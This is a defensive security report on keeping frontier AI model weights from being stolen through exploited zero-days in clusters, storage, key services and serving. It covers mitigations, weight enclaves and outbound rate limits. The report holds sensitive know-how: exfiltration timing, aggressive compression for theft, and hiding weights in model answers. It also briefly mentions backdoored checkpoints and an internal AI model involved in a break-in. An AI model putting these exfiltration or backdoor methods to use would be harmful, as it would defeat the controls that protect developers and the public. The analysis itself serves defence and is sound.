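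If an operator replaces the signing key while the attacker still has a backdoor on the console, the attacker will probably steal the new key too. In SC Media's *Patched VMware vCenter bug targeted in ransomware campaigns*, Lydia Zhang of Ridge Security recommends isolating the affected systems and preserving evidence, then rotating privileged credentials after containment. Installing a fresh console from a trusted copy is often easier than proving that the old one is clean.

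Network Security Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Exploit Critical VMware vCenter Zero-Day to Gain Admin Access* (2026) advises operators to rotate signing material and administrator credentials if they find signs of compromise. A company guarding model weights should probably not wait for signs, because the attackers had at least ten weeks and, as Cyber Security 360 points out, finding no indicators doesn't rule out a break-in. Replacing vCenter's signing key briefly disrupts logins. Resetting a whole Windows domain is far more disruptive, so waiting for evidence is more reasonable there.

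Slurm commonly identifies users through a program called MUNGE, which requires every machine in the cluster to hold the same secret key. An attacker with full control of one machine can read the key and submit jobs as any user. After a VM escape or a kernel exploit on one Slurm machine, the operator has to replace the key on all of them. Kubernetes normally keeps its token-signing key on the control-plane machines, which manage the cluster, so an attacker on an ordinary worker machine doesn't get it.

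### Restricting access to the console

Before 19 November, operators could only have used general restrictions. The Dutch cybersecurity centre NCSC (2026) calls it good practice to make vCenter and its hosts reachable only from a separate management environment. Keeping vCenter off the internet would not have been enough, because Armory Castle reached it from inside the network. Zhang likewise objects that restricting access to trusted networks does not stop an attacker who has already broken in.

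How much this objection matters depends on how many machines the operator trusts. If vCenter accepts connections only from two administration machines and the hosts it manages, the compromised Linux appliance can't reach the directory service, and the attackers have to take over one of those machines first. IT-Administrator reports that Mandiant recommends restricting the directory service's port (2012) and the web interface to trusted systems. A short allowlist is the measure most likely to have stopped Armory Castle at vCenter, even though nobody knew about the flaw. It would have failed if the list had included the BeyondTrust appliance, a remote-support tool of the kind administrators add for convenience.

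The allowlist also has to be somewhere the attacker can't edit it. Anyone who gets into vCenter's management interface can switch off its built-in firewall, and Armory Castle had that access. Mandiant's hardening tool puts the rules in the underlying operating system instead, which is safer, but an attacker with full control of the appliance can remove those rules too. *Hardening VMware vSphere Against BRICKSTORM*, a summary of Mandiant's April 2026 guide, recommends filtering at both the hardware and the host level. A physical firewall with its own administrators stays in place when an attacker takes over vCenter, but the attacker may be able to disable a virtual firewall that runs as a guest under the same console.

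The same guide tells administrators to work only from dedicated machines that they don't use for email or browsing. This mainly prevents the theft of passwords and login sessions. It would not have stopped an exploit that needs no password, but it makes a short allowlist practical, because there are fewer machines to put on it.

Outbound filtering would have made the attack somewhat harder. One of the attackers' backdoors received its commands through the chat service Slack, which a vCenter server or a Linux appliance in a training cluster rarely has a reason to contact. The attackers who used the July flaw installed a program that connects outwards, which gets past a firewall that only blocks incoming connections. But a filter on vCenter alone would not have stopped the theft of the Active Directory database, because the files went from a host to the BeyondTrust appliance, and the operator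 would also have had to block traffic between those two machines.

Broadcom now also sells VMware HyperArmor, announced in October 2026, which it says can block attacks on unpatched ESX hosts without a reboot. According to ASCII.jp's *VMwareはセキュリティを提供する企業 Broadcom買収から3年後の現在地* (2026), the product also requires a one-time code for SSH logins to a host. This might have hindered the attackers' move from vCenter to the hosts. However, these capabilities are the vendor's own claims, and the product protects the hosts, whereas the November flaw was in the console.

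### Detecting an intruder on the console

Security software inside the guests is little use for detecting these attacks. The Stack reports that Mandiant studied a criminal group that also worked through vCenter, and described its activity at the hypervisor layer as "invisible to any EDR or security agent" inside the guest (EDR is endpoint detection software). The operator has to rely mostly on records from the console and the hosts, which an intruder with full control can delete.

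The records should therefore go to a separate system as they are written, and the console's administrators should have no rights there. MeriTalk's *CISA Flags Actively Exploited Cisco ISE Flaw With No Workaround* reports that in September, after a flaw in Cisco's identity management product was exploited, Cisco told administrators to check logs held outside the appliance because attackers might have altered the local ones. Separate logs could have shortened the Armory Castle intrusion and would have helped the operator work out which keys to replace, though they would not have blocked it.

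Alerts are easier to design for a training cluster than for an ordinary company, because little should change during a long run. A new vCenter administrator, an unknown SSH key on a host or a cloned training guest is rare enough to justify waking someone up. Network Security Magazine lists several signs of this intrusion, including an unexpected account whose name begins with "sps-" and requests that change the console's SSH setting.

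The alert has to fire as soon as SSH is switched on. IT-Administrator reports that the attackers switched SSH on, stole the master key and database password, and immediately switched it off again, so a nightly check of the settings would have found nothing wrong. Forged tokens are harder to catch because the resulting logins look normal. One method is to look for logins without a matching record of vCenter issuing the token, which works only if the operator collects both login and token-issuance records.

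Operators should also compare each host's own list of running virtual machines with the console's list. *Infiltrating Defenses* (Crumpton and Clancy, 2024) describes an intrusion into the research network of MITRE, a US non-profit, and links the attackers to the same group. They abused virtual machines through vpxuser, the account that vCenter uses to manage its hosts. Someone with access to that account can start a virtual machine directly on a host, and it may never appear in the console.

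### NVIDIA's Container Toolkit and Ray

Unlike vCenter, cluster software is meant to run code that other people submit, which complicates mitigation. Two cases from AI clusters show how much the available mitigations can differ.

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to a machine's accelerators. To do this, it runs small helper programs, called hooks, with full rights on the host whenever a container starts. In July 2025 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23266, which researchers at the cloud security company Wiz had demonstrated at a hacking competition in May. One hook accepted settings from the container's image, the packaged files from which a container starts, so whoever prepared the image could use them to run code with full rights on the host. On a shared machine, they could then access every other customer's containers and data.

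The faulty hook only helped containers built for a newer version of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, run on machines with an older driver. NVIDIA published a configuration setting that disabled the hook, which removed the vulnerable path completely. Operators could check in advance which jobs needed the hook. The setting affected only containers started afterwards, and long training jobs already under way could continue, which made it much less disruptive than disabling nested virtualisation for Januscape.

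NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters. A cluster that still runs an older version without the setting is now exposed only because nobody has updated it. However, NVIDIA's first fix for an earlier container escape in the toolkit, disclosed in September 2024, was incomplete, and NVIDIA had to issue a second.

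Operators of Ray had no such setting. Ray accepts jobs through a network interface that required no authentication by default, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the cluster. Researchers reported this and four other flaws in 2023. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, fixed the other four but declined to treat the open interface (CVE-2023-48022) as a flaw, arguing that Ray is meant to run submitted code and that operators should keep it inside a network they control.

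This argument has some merit, because a password on the job interface does not limit what a legitimate user's job can do, and an operator who trusted the password might neglect to isolate the network. But many operators did not isolate Ray anyway. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting exposed Ray clusters since September 2023. They had stolen database passwords and cloud credentials, and used some of the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Because the official record marked the flaw as disputed, some scanning tools did not report it, so the owners may not have known they had anything to fix.

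Ray 2.52, released in November 2025, added an option to require a token from users before they submit jobs. Its developers described this as an extra layer of defence and still told operators to isolate the network. In the same month, Oligo reported a new campaign in which compromised Ray clusters attacked others. Network isolation, normally a temporary measure, had been the only one available for more than two years before the release, and it remains the only one on clusters where the operator has not turned on the token requirement.

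Network isolation is also easy to get wrong. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that the security company Lava found more than 2,000 GPU servers at about 300 organisations with a monitoring tool that anyone on the internet could read without logging in. A flaw in the tool, since fixed, let outsiders crash it and potentially slow the work on the same machine. Stealing weights would take much more than this flaw, but so many exposed servers suggest that operators often expose internal services without noticing. An operator who relies on isolation for Ray should test it from outside the cluster and from an ordinary job inside it.

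### Limiting what a compromised job can reach

Kubernetes has three kinds of restriction that help when the flaw is unknown or a job has already been compromised. The first is admission rules, which check each request to start a job before the cluster accepts it. They can reject containers that would have full rights on the host, mount its disks or use images from outside the company's own store. An attacker with permission to start jobs then can't gain control of a machine just by requesting it.

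Admission rules would have given only partial protection against the Container Toolkit flaw. The malicious container needed no special rights, and the dangerous setting was inside the image, so a rule that checks only the job description would have missed it. A rule that accepts only approved images would have blocked an outsider's image, but not an approved image built on a poisoned package.

Network policies control which containers can exchange traffic. Kubernetes allows all such traffic unless the operator restricts it. For Ray, a policy can limit access to the job interface to one gateway that checks users' identities, which is a reasonable substitute for the missing login. However, the machines in a Ray cluster need to communicate freely with each other, so the gateway doesn't restrict code already running in a Ray job. Teams that don't trust each other's code need separate Ray clusters.

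Some network plug-ins don't enforce Kubernetes network policies, even though Kubernetes accepts the policies without an error. The policies also usually don't cover jobs that use the host's network connection, or traffic on the separate fast network that links the accelerators, and large training jobs often use both. The operator has to divide the fast network with the switches' own controls.

A job's service account determines what the job can do through the Kubernetes API. By default, Kubernetes gives each container a token for its account, and an attacker who takes over the container gets the token. Most training jobs don't need one, so the operator can turn it off for them. If a job needs to start other containers, its permission to do so should cover only its own namespace, a named section of the cluster. An attacker with that permission can still read any password or key stored in the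 namespace by attaching it to a new container, so credentials for different projects should be kept in different namespaces.

These limits weaken once an attacker escapes from a container to its host. The attacker can then ignore network policies on that machine and collect the tokens of every container running there. Running sensitive jobs on dedicated machines leaves fewer tokens to collect. But the training job's credentials must still let it load and save checkpoints, and no admission rule or network policy can remove that access without stopping the job.

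## Temporary mitigation of storage and encryption keys

An attacker who exploits a flaw in the storage system may not need the training job's credentials to reach its checkpoints. The risk to them then depends largely on how many copies exist, which machines can read them and how the operator manages the encryption keys.

### How jobs write and read checkpoints

Suppose again that a job runs on 500 hosts and saves a 10-terabyte checkpoint every hour. Each host writes a 20-gigabyte slice, usually to a parallel file system, which spreads files over many storage servers so that hundreds of machines can write at once. At a combined 100 gigabytes per second, the save takes less than two minutes. The operator then typically copies some checkpoints to cheaper object storage and deletes the rest, because 60 days of hourly checkpoints would fill 14.4 petabytes.

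Far more machines can read the checkpoints than need to. When a machine fails, its replacement has to load the same slice of the checkpoint, and the scheduler may choose any spare in the cluster. Operators therefore often let thousands of machines mount the volume, which makes its files appear as if they were on a local disk. Evaluation teams also copy checkpoints for testing, engineers convert them into smaller formats, and backup software copies whatever its settings cover.

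RAND observes that most uses of weights don't require flexible read access to all of them. An evaluation team, for example, can often send its test questions to a running copy of the model without handling the files. Researchers who study the weights themselves are an exception. If an operator works out in advance who needs the files, it has fewer machines to cut off in an emergency.

### Envelope encryption

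Envelope encryption uses a data key to encrypt the checkpoint and a master key, held in a separate key service, to encrypt the data key. For one slice, it works as follows:

1. The host asks the key service for a new data key. The service generates a random 256-bit key and returns it in two forms, one readable and one encrypted ("wrapped") under the master key.
2. The host encrypts its slice with the readable key before the slice leaves the machine.
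3. The host sends the encrypted slice and the wrapped key to storage, and erases the readable key from its memory.
4. To load the slice later, a host fetches both and sends the wrapped key to the key service. The service checks the host's permission, logs the request, and returns the unwrapped key.

The master key never leaves the key service, which only has to process 32-byte keys and can run on a few closely guarded machines. An attacker who takes over the storage gets encrypted slices and wrapped keys, and can't read either without the key service. This works even while defenders don't know about the storage flaw.

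The protection is weaker if the storage or backup product manages its own keys. CESNET's *Veeam Backup & Replication opravuje 3 zraniteľnosti* describes a flaw in Veeam's backup software that let a user with a view-only role change or delete a master key. The owner could have lost a way to recover encrypted backups, though this would not have revealed any data.

Envelope encryption does not protect against a compromised training host. An attacker on the host can send the key service the same request as the training job, with the same credentials, and get the same key. The service could require attestation, a hardware-signed proof of which code the host is running. However, attestation is usually used with confidential computing, which *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) still lists among the ten most important areas for further work.

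### The first hours after a storage zero-day

Suppose the storage vendor confirms a flaw that lets anyone who can reach the storage servers read and change any file, and it has no fix yet. The quickest measure is to reduce the number of machines that can mount the volume. If 3,000 machines have access and the job uses 500, the operator can block the other 2,500 without interrupting training. Blocking them at the network switches is better than using the storage system's own access list, which the flaw may let an attacker bypass. Blocking doesn't remove copies those machines have already made, and it doesn't stop an attacker on one of the remaining 500.

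Storage vendors often give similar advice. According to ifun.de's *Synology*, a flaw in Synology's storage devices let attackers, under certain conditions, read or alter files without logging in. Synology had fixes for two newer versions of its system but not for several others, and told the remaining users to switch off the affected login service. When Security.NL published *Veel QNAP NAS-systemen kwetsbaar voor Linux Dirty Frag-lek*, QNAP had no fix for a Linux kernel flaw and advised owners to remove remote shell access from ordinary accounts, switch off untrusted services and keep the devices off the internet. TechRadar's *PHP security issues could also threaten your NAS device* reports much the same advice from QNAP for a later flaw, again with no date for a fix. A research team might well have left a copy of a checkpoint on one of these devices, even though nobody would run a large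 training job from them.

Making finished checkpoints read-only prevents a compromised job from overwriting them, but the files can still be copied, and an attacker who controls the storage server can ignore the setting. Read-only access also can't repair an altered checkpoint, so the operator should check the files before applying the setting and keep a second copy on a different storage product.

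Deleting surplus copies reduces the number of places an attacker can steal from. Deleted files often survive in snapshots and backups, so the operator has to remove them there too. If each model has its own master key, the operator can instead destroy that key, which makes every encrypted copy of the model unreadable, including forgotten ones. Neither method stops an attacker who already has readable weights from using them. Deletion can also destroy the last untampered checkpoint and evidence of the break-in, so it is safer to delete converted copies and old evaluation copies than the main series of checkpoints.

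An operator can take a model completely offline if nobody is using it. Its 2 terabytes of weights fit on one drive, and copying them at 1 gigabyte per second takes about 33 minutes. The operator then deletes the online copies, locks the drive away and stores the encryption keys elsewhere. This can't undo an earlier theft, and the drive itself must be guarded. OpenAI (2026) reports taking a related step for a different reason. It deactivated and encrypted one of its internal research models and withdrew researchers' access after the model was involved in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

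### Limiting and replacing keys

The operator can also limit how many data keys the key service unwraps per hour. If every slice has its own key, restarting the job takes 500 unwrappings, so a limit of 600 an hour allows one restart an hour. At that limit, an attacker would need about a week to unwrap all 100,000 data keys in an archive of 200 checkpoints.

An attacker needs only one good checkpoint, and the 500 key unwrappings needed to decrypt it fit within a single hour's limit. The limit is even less useful if all 500 slices share one data key, because a single request then exposes the whole model. It is better to restrict each host to the key for its own slice, so that an attacker on one host could decrypt only about 4 gigabytes of the 2 terabytes of weights, though the operator would have to reassign slices whenever a machine was replaced. Neither limit can take back keys that the service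 has already released.

A stricter measure is for the operator to remove the job's permission to unwrap data keys during the exposure window and have two people restore it briefly for each restart. The job can keep running because it needs only new data keys to save checkpoints and doesn't need old ones until it restarts. If this adds ten minutes to a restart, 4,000 idle accelerators at $3 an hour each cost $2,000. A failure can force a restart at any time, so staff have to be on duty around the clock. An attacker on a training host can still read the new data keys that the host receives and the part of the model in its memory.

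Replacing keys can mean rewrapping or re-encryption. Rewrapping encrypts a checkpoint's data keys under a new master key and leaves the checkpoint itself unchanged. This is quick because the service handles only a few bytes per slice. Re-encryption also replaces the data keys, so machines have to read and rewrite every file. For 200 checkpoints totaling 2 petabytes, this takes about 28 hours at 20 gigabytes per second.

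Which one the operator needs depends on what the attacker has:

| What the attacker probably has | What the operator should do | What remains lost |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted files and wrapped keys | Rewrap the data keys, then destroy the old master key | Nothing readable, provided the attacker never used the key service |
| Some readable data keys, but no files yet | Re-encrypt those files and delete the old versions | Any file that the attacker copied unnoticed |
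| The master key | Re-encrypt everything under a new master key | Every file whose encrypted version the attacker has copied |
| Readable weights | Re-encrypt to protect later checkpoints | The stolen model |

In the top row of the table, the stolen files become useless only when the operator destroys the old master key. If the operator rewraps the keys but keeps the old master key active, an attacker who later gets access to the key service can still unwrap the stolen copies. As with vCenter's signing key, the operator should remove the intruder, here from the training hosts, before replacing anything.

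### The Dell RecoverPoint zero-day

Dell's RecoverPoint for Virtual Machines copies virtual machines so that their owner can restore them after a failure. In February 2026, Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues reported in *From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT* that a group they suspect of links to China had been exploiting a flaw in RecoverPoint (CVE-2026-22769) since at least mid-2024. Dell had left a fixed administrator password in the product's configuration files. Anyone who knew the password and could reach the appliance over the network could install their own program and take full control.

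The researchers, from Google and Mandiant, found the flaw while investigating several RecoverPoint appliances that were communicating with the attackers' servers. The attackers had altered a script that ran at startup so their backdoor would survive a restart. In September 2025 they replaced the backdoor with a newer one that was harder to analyse. They also moved on to the VMware systems, where they added temporary network ports to existing virtual machines and used these ports to reach other internal systems. Ukhanov and colleagues could not confirm how the attackers first got in.

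Dell published *DSA-2026-079* on 17 February, the same day as the Google report, and told customers to upgrade to a corrected version or run a repair script. Customers on one older version could run the script instead of migrating to a newer release and then installing the fix. According to GCVE, a public database of vulnerabilities, CISA listed the flaw on 18 February and set a deadline of 21 February.

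Dell therefore gave no public advice before the fix, and for more than a year and a half only general measures could have helped. Dell's advisory says the product belongs on a trusted internal network behind firewalls. As with vCenter, a short allowlist would have been more useful. If the training guests had encrypted their checkpoints before writing them to disk, the appliance would have held only encrypted copies. After the fix, operators still had to check each appliance for a backdoor.

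Attackers continue to find such flaws in backup software. *Another Acronis Backup Plugin Zero-Day Exploited in Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in December Acronis patched a flaw in its backup plugin for web-hosting servers, after attackers had used it. None of these accounts names a frontier developer's weight store among the victims. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models apparently came from people who had been given the files, not from a storage flaw. The case for protecting weights against storage zero-days therefore rests on attacks against other organisations, though a developer might never discover or announce that its weights had been stolen this way.

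### Altered checkpoints

An attacker who can write to storage may alter a checkpoint, for instance to make the finished model misbehave when given a particular phrase. Modern encryption usually detects changes made without the data key, but not changes made by an attacker who has the key.

A signed manifest makes such changes visible. Each host hashes its slice, producing a short number that changes if any part of the file changes. A separate machine collects the 500 hashes, adds the training step and the hash of the previous manifest, and signs the list with a private key. Including the previous manifest's hash prevents an attacker from removing a checkpoint from the series unnoticed. The signature shows that a file has not changed since signing, but not that it was good when signed, because a compromised host can alter its slice before hashing it.

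The operator should keep copies of the manifests on a system with different software and different administrators. Otherwise, an attacker could replace the newest checkpoint with an older one whose manifest is valid. The copies need little storage, since 500 hashes of 32 bytes take up 16 kilobytes.

Hashes can reveal damage, but repairing it takes an intact copy. Many storage systems offer snapshots that even an administrator can't change or delete before a set date. The storage software enforces that rule, so a serious flaw in the software may let an attacker bypass it. A disconnected copy is safer. Backup systems can also be vulnerable, so an operator can't assume that an older copy is genuine just because it came from one. TechRadar's *Veeam says security flaws may be exposing backup servers to attacks* describes a flaw that let any logged-in user of a company's Windows domain manipulate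 files in a backup repository.

Suppose the storage vendor announces a zero-day at noon on Thursday. The operator has a week of hourly checkpoints and keeps their manifests on a separate system. The storage logs show a suspicious connection at 02:00 on Monday, and the checkpoint from 13:00 on Tuesday no longer matches its manifest. A machine failed at 13:30 that day, and the job resumed from that checkpoint without checking its hashes.

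| Checkpoint | Matches its manifest | Can the operator trust it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 01:00 | Yes | Yes, unless the break-in began before the first suspicious connection |
| Tuesday 12:00 | Yes | Yes, if the attacker never controlled a training host |
| Tuesday 13:00 | No | No, but it is worth keeping as evidence |
| Tuesday 15:00 to Thursday noon | Yes | No, because the job may have built them on the altered checkpoint |

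The last row is the easiest to get wrong because the later checkpoints have valid signatures, but the hosts computed the signed hashes after the job had loaded a file that may already have been altered. If the attacker altered the file only after the job resumed, the later checkpoints are fine. File timestamps can't reliably show which happened first, since the attacker could have changed them. The operator could compare the altered checkpoint with the one from 12:00. An hour of training normally changes the weights only slightly, so a crude edit might stand out, but a careful one might not.

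Going back to Tuesday 12:00 discards 48 hours of work, or $576,000 at $3 per accelerator-hour. Going back to Monday 01:00 discards 83 hours, or about $1 million. The extra $420,000 is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so the operator should choose Monday unless there is good evidence that the training hosts were clean. Monday is still only a best guess, because the RecoverPoint attackers went unnoticed for more than a year. If the job had checked the hashes when it resumed on Tuesday, it would have rejected an altered file and gone back to the 12:00 checkpoint, losing one more hour of training, or $12,000.

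## Designing systems so that one exploited flaw cannot release the weights

Attackers had used the vCenter flaw for about eleven weeks, and the RecoverPoint flaw for more than a year and a half, before operators knew which product to protect. Instead of mitigating each flaw as it appears, operators can assume that an attacker already has a working exploit for some part of the cluster, and build the system so that this exploit alone doesn't get the weights out.

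There are good reasons to assume that attackers will exploit some flaw. Nevo notes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that leading AI companies can have codebases of up to billions of lines, which makes them hard to secure. His list of attacks, taken from RAND's 2024 study, includes both finding individual zero-days and having "direct access to zero-days at scale". Blocking one flaw does little to stop an attacker with a large stock of them.

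Protection therefore has to hold after software has failed. Gekker and colleagues, several of whom work at RAND, want the main protections of a future device for storing weights to come from hardware "that cannot be bypassed by any software compromise". Thiergart and colleagues make a similar claim for their limit on outgoing data, which should prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected".

Such a system takes years to build, so an operator can't wait until it hears about a zero-day. Nevo writes that if US national security depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states tomorrow, "we'd still be years away" from being able to do it. He recommends developing the tools now, even if companies don't use all of them immediately. The SL5 draft (version 0.1, March 2026) covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features. The task force wants companies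 to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to make the switch within six months of deciding to.

### Weight enclaves

The draft describes a network with no connection to any outside network, including the internet. Researchers work on this network, and models can run experiments on it in confined machines. The network contains weight enclaves, which are isolated zones for systems that need direct access to protected weights. These include systems for training, running the model and studying its internals.

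Cutting the outside connection would have disrupted the vCenter attack. One of Armory Castle's backdoors took its commands through Slack, and the stolen files probably left through a remote-support appliance. Neither route works on a disconnected network. An attacker would have to bring code in through a supplier, an insider or a delivery of data, and then find another way to get the weights out. That is much harder but still possible, and RAND's list of attacks includes digital access to disconnected networks.

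Facilities on the network can still communicate with each other. Traffic between them passes through two encryption devices in series, each from a different manufacturer. If an attacker has a zero-day that breaks one device, the other still encrypts the traffic.

Machines inside an enclave run only programs that the company has tested and signed, and staff can't write and run code there interactively. An intruder therefore can't simply install a tool such as BONESAW, but may be able to exploit a flaw in a signed program to make it do something its developers never intended. The draft extends the signing rule to the small programs that carry out individual calculations on an accelerator. According to the draft, an attacker could still combine approved operations to leak data. Firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, or engineers could merge them into larger units and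 verify those. The draft leaves open whether either method works for ordinary training.

Signing also slows down patching. Staff have to bring each fix in from outside, screen it, test it and sign it, so a flaw may stay unpatched longer than on an ordinary cluster. This trade-off is reasonable if an attacker who exploits the flaw still can't get the weights out, but less so if the flaw lets an attacker damage a model.

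The last barrier is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. A link that physically can't exceed a certain rate keeps its limit even if an attacker controls the computers at both ends. An ordinary firewall can also limit traffic, but its software may have a zero-day of its own. The hardware limit applies only to outgoing data, so training data can enter faster. The draft leaves operators to choose the rate according to the size of the model and the attackers they expect.

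### How long a theft takes under an outbound limit

The time needed to copy a model through a limited link is

T = P × q / (c × R)

where P is the number of parameters, q is the number of bits per parameter, c is the factor by which the thief compresses the weights, and R is the limit in bits per second. For a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, without compression, a limit of 10 megabits per second gives 1.6 million seconds, or 18.5 days. A limit of 1 megabit per second gives 185 days.

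| Outbound limit | No compression | 4-fold | 14-fold | 160-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 1.3 days | 2.8 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days | 13 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 5.1 years | 1.3 years | 132 days | 12 days |

Suppose an intruder could send data out of an enclave for roughly 77 days, the time the vCenter flaw was in use before its fix. At 10 megabits per second, they could take four complete copies of the weights. At 1 megabit per second, they would have about 42% of the uncompressed weights, which is probably worth far less than a whole model. With fourfold compression, however, they would finish in 46 days, a month before the fix.

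The operator can also solve the formula for the limit needed to withstand an intrusion of a given length. Withstanding 77 days requires a limit of about 600 kilobits per second against fourfold compression, or about 170 kilobits per second against 14-fold compression.

Limiting the outbound data rate delays a theft but doesn't rule it out. A link at 1 megabit per second can carry 3.9 terabytes in a year, nearly twice the size of the uncompressed model. Somebody has to notice the intruder before the whole model can be copied out, so the draft also calls for monitoring and a running count of outgoing data.

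### Compressing weights in order to steal them

Companies commonly compress models two- or fourfold to run them more cheaply. They can't go much further because the compressed model has to stay fast and accurate. A thief can compress the model further and spend weeks repairing it after the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps.

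The compression method splits each layer's weights into small groups and clusters similar ones. It stores only a short list of typical groups and, for each original group, a record of which entry it most resembles. It then compresses the remaining error in the same way, up to four times. After the approximate model is rebuilt, further training helps recover its abilities.

The table gives their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

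| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (original score 56.5) | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B (original score 70.5) | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

At 14-fold compression (Brown and colleagues call it 16-fold), the smaller model lost only 1.6 points on the exam, and the recovery training used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. The exam score slightly understates the damage, because the model also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text.

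The larger model lost 22 points at 11-fold compression, which would make the stolen copy much less useful. But it got only a twentieth as much recovery training as the smaller one, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress or just need more recovery training.

Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress, and suggest that Llama-3-70B might shrink 160-fold. For that model, they measured only how closely the restored weights matched the originals, not whether the restored model worked. The 160-fold figure is therefore still speculative, but it would be unwise to rely on a limit that fails at 14-fold compression.

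The thief also has to compress the weights inside the data centre before sending anything. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the defender might notice the extra computation. In a weight enclave, the thief would also have to get the compression program past the signing rule or build it out of approved operations.

Making the weights harder to compress doesn't help much. Brown and colleagues added a penalty during training that made the weights less alike, and the compressed model grew by only about 3–10%. Their preferred defence is a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was in use. It survived ordinary further training, though they didn't test it against a thief trying to remove it. A watermark can help a company trace a leak only after the weights have been stolen.

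### Output that needs bandwidth

A limit on outbound data works only if the model's legitimate output is much smaller than its weights, which isn't the case for a popular public service. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million users who each receive ten pages of text a day. Serving them takes about 280 megabits per second, and a thief using all of that bandwidth could copy the trillion-parameter model in 16 hours.

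Thiergart and colleagues consider a different use, mainly by a company whose models do much of its research internally, so that most of a model's value no longer comes from serving customers. One megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens of English text per second, which is a lot for an internal research team. The operator can reduce the output further by removing the model's intermediate reasoning, or by analysing results inside the enclave and sending out only a summary. The model could also send out a high-level plan for less capable models to carry out elsewhere. If the output still isn't small compared with the weights, the operator needs other controls, according to the draft.

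If the operator of a public service checks that all outgoing traffic looks like normal answers, a thief can't openly send out files of weights and has to hide the data in the answers, for example in the choice between two equally suitable words. Brown and colleagues estimate how long this would take for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, assuming that the thief controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the bits sent to those accounts.

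| What an average user receives each day | No compression | 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

The right-hand column assumes a badly degraded copy. Brown and colleagues call 32-fold compression extreme, although they report that a model keeps some of its ability at that level. They also assume a fixed 0.1% chance of detection per day, which means a thief using text alone would escape detection about 0.2% of the time without compression and 83% of the time with it. The 0.1% is a guess that heavily affects these escape rates, but not the difference that images and voice make.

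An operator can therefore improve security a lot by generating images and voice on separate machines. The main model then sends those machines only text, over a slow link, so a thief who controls the main model's server can't use the much larger media files to carry the model's weights out.

The operator can also check that the answers come from the model. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and uses a random number to choose one. If a trusted machine supplies the random numbers and records each question, a second server can rerun the question and should get almost the same answer. An answer that someone has altered to carry hidden data won't match. Brown and colleagues mention work by Rinberg and colleagues (2025) on this approach, called inference verification.

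The operator needs to check only a small fraction of answers. After 14-fold compression, a trillion-parameter model is about 1.1 trillion bits. A 500-word answer can hide perhaps 2,400 of them, so the thief has to alter about 480 million answers. If the operator reran one answer in a million, the sample would include several hundred altered ones.

The check must tolerate some mismatches, because small numerical differences between machines sometimes change a token even when nobody has tampered with the output. A patient thief could hide data in those mismatches. The checking server also needs its own copy of the weights, so it has to be in an enclave. It should run different software from the first server where possible, because otherwise the same zero-day might work on both.

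### Several leaks at once

The formula assumes a single outlet, but a large company may keep the same model in several enclaves, each with its own limit. An intruder who controls ten enclaves, each limited to 1 megabit per second, can take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in 18.5 days instead of 185. The operator can prevent this by setting a total limit for each model and dividing it among the enclaves.

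The intruder can also steal the weights a little at a time over several break-ins. Buck Shlegeris first proposed a defence against this, in which the operator regularly transforms the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues tested it and found that a thief can largely undo the transformation mathematically. They easily recovered one layer by inserting it into a smaller working model, but found a whole model much harder to recover. The defence may slow a thief down, but an operator shouldn't set a higher outbound limit because of it.

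The weights can also be stolen on drives. The draft tells operators to use encrypted drives for any transfer too large for the outbound limit, and one ordinary drive can hold the entire model. The draft also requires two authorised people for operations on the weights, which makes theft by one insider harder. But a company that moves drives between sites every day still gives thieves many more opportunities than one that rarely does.

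### Confidential computing and attested key release

The outbound limit helps once an attacker can read the weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent even an attacker with full control of the host from reading them.

Attestation can extend this protection to the keys that unlock the weights, so that stolen credentials are no longer enough to get a data key. With attested key release, the accelerator first has to prove what it is running:

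1. When the accelerator starts, it hashes its firmware and stores the results.
2. The key service sends it a random number. The accelerator signs this number and the hashes with a private key that the manufacturer put in the chip.
3. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions. The fresh random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old answer.
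4. If everything matches, the service encrypts the data key so that only this accelerator can read it.
5. The accelerator blocks the host's access to the relevant memory and then decrypts the weights. It encrypts any results before it lets the host read them again.

An attacker who controls the host can pass these messages along, delay them or block them, but can't read the weights or the key. Once a firmware flaw becomes known, the operator can remove the flawed version from the approved list. The key service then refuses every accelerator that still runs it, including any that an administrator forgot to patch. Accelerators that already have the weights keep them until they restart.

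Attestation identifies the code on a machine but can't show that the code has no flaws. An accelerator with an undiscovered zero-day in its approved firmware passes every check. Attestation works best if the approved code is short enough for experts to examine thoroughly, which is hardly true of today's systems. According to Gekker and colleagues, even the most advanced installations depend on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights if compromised.

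### Gaps and known breaks in protected hardware

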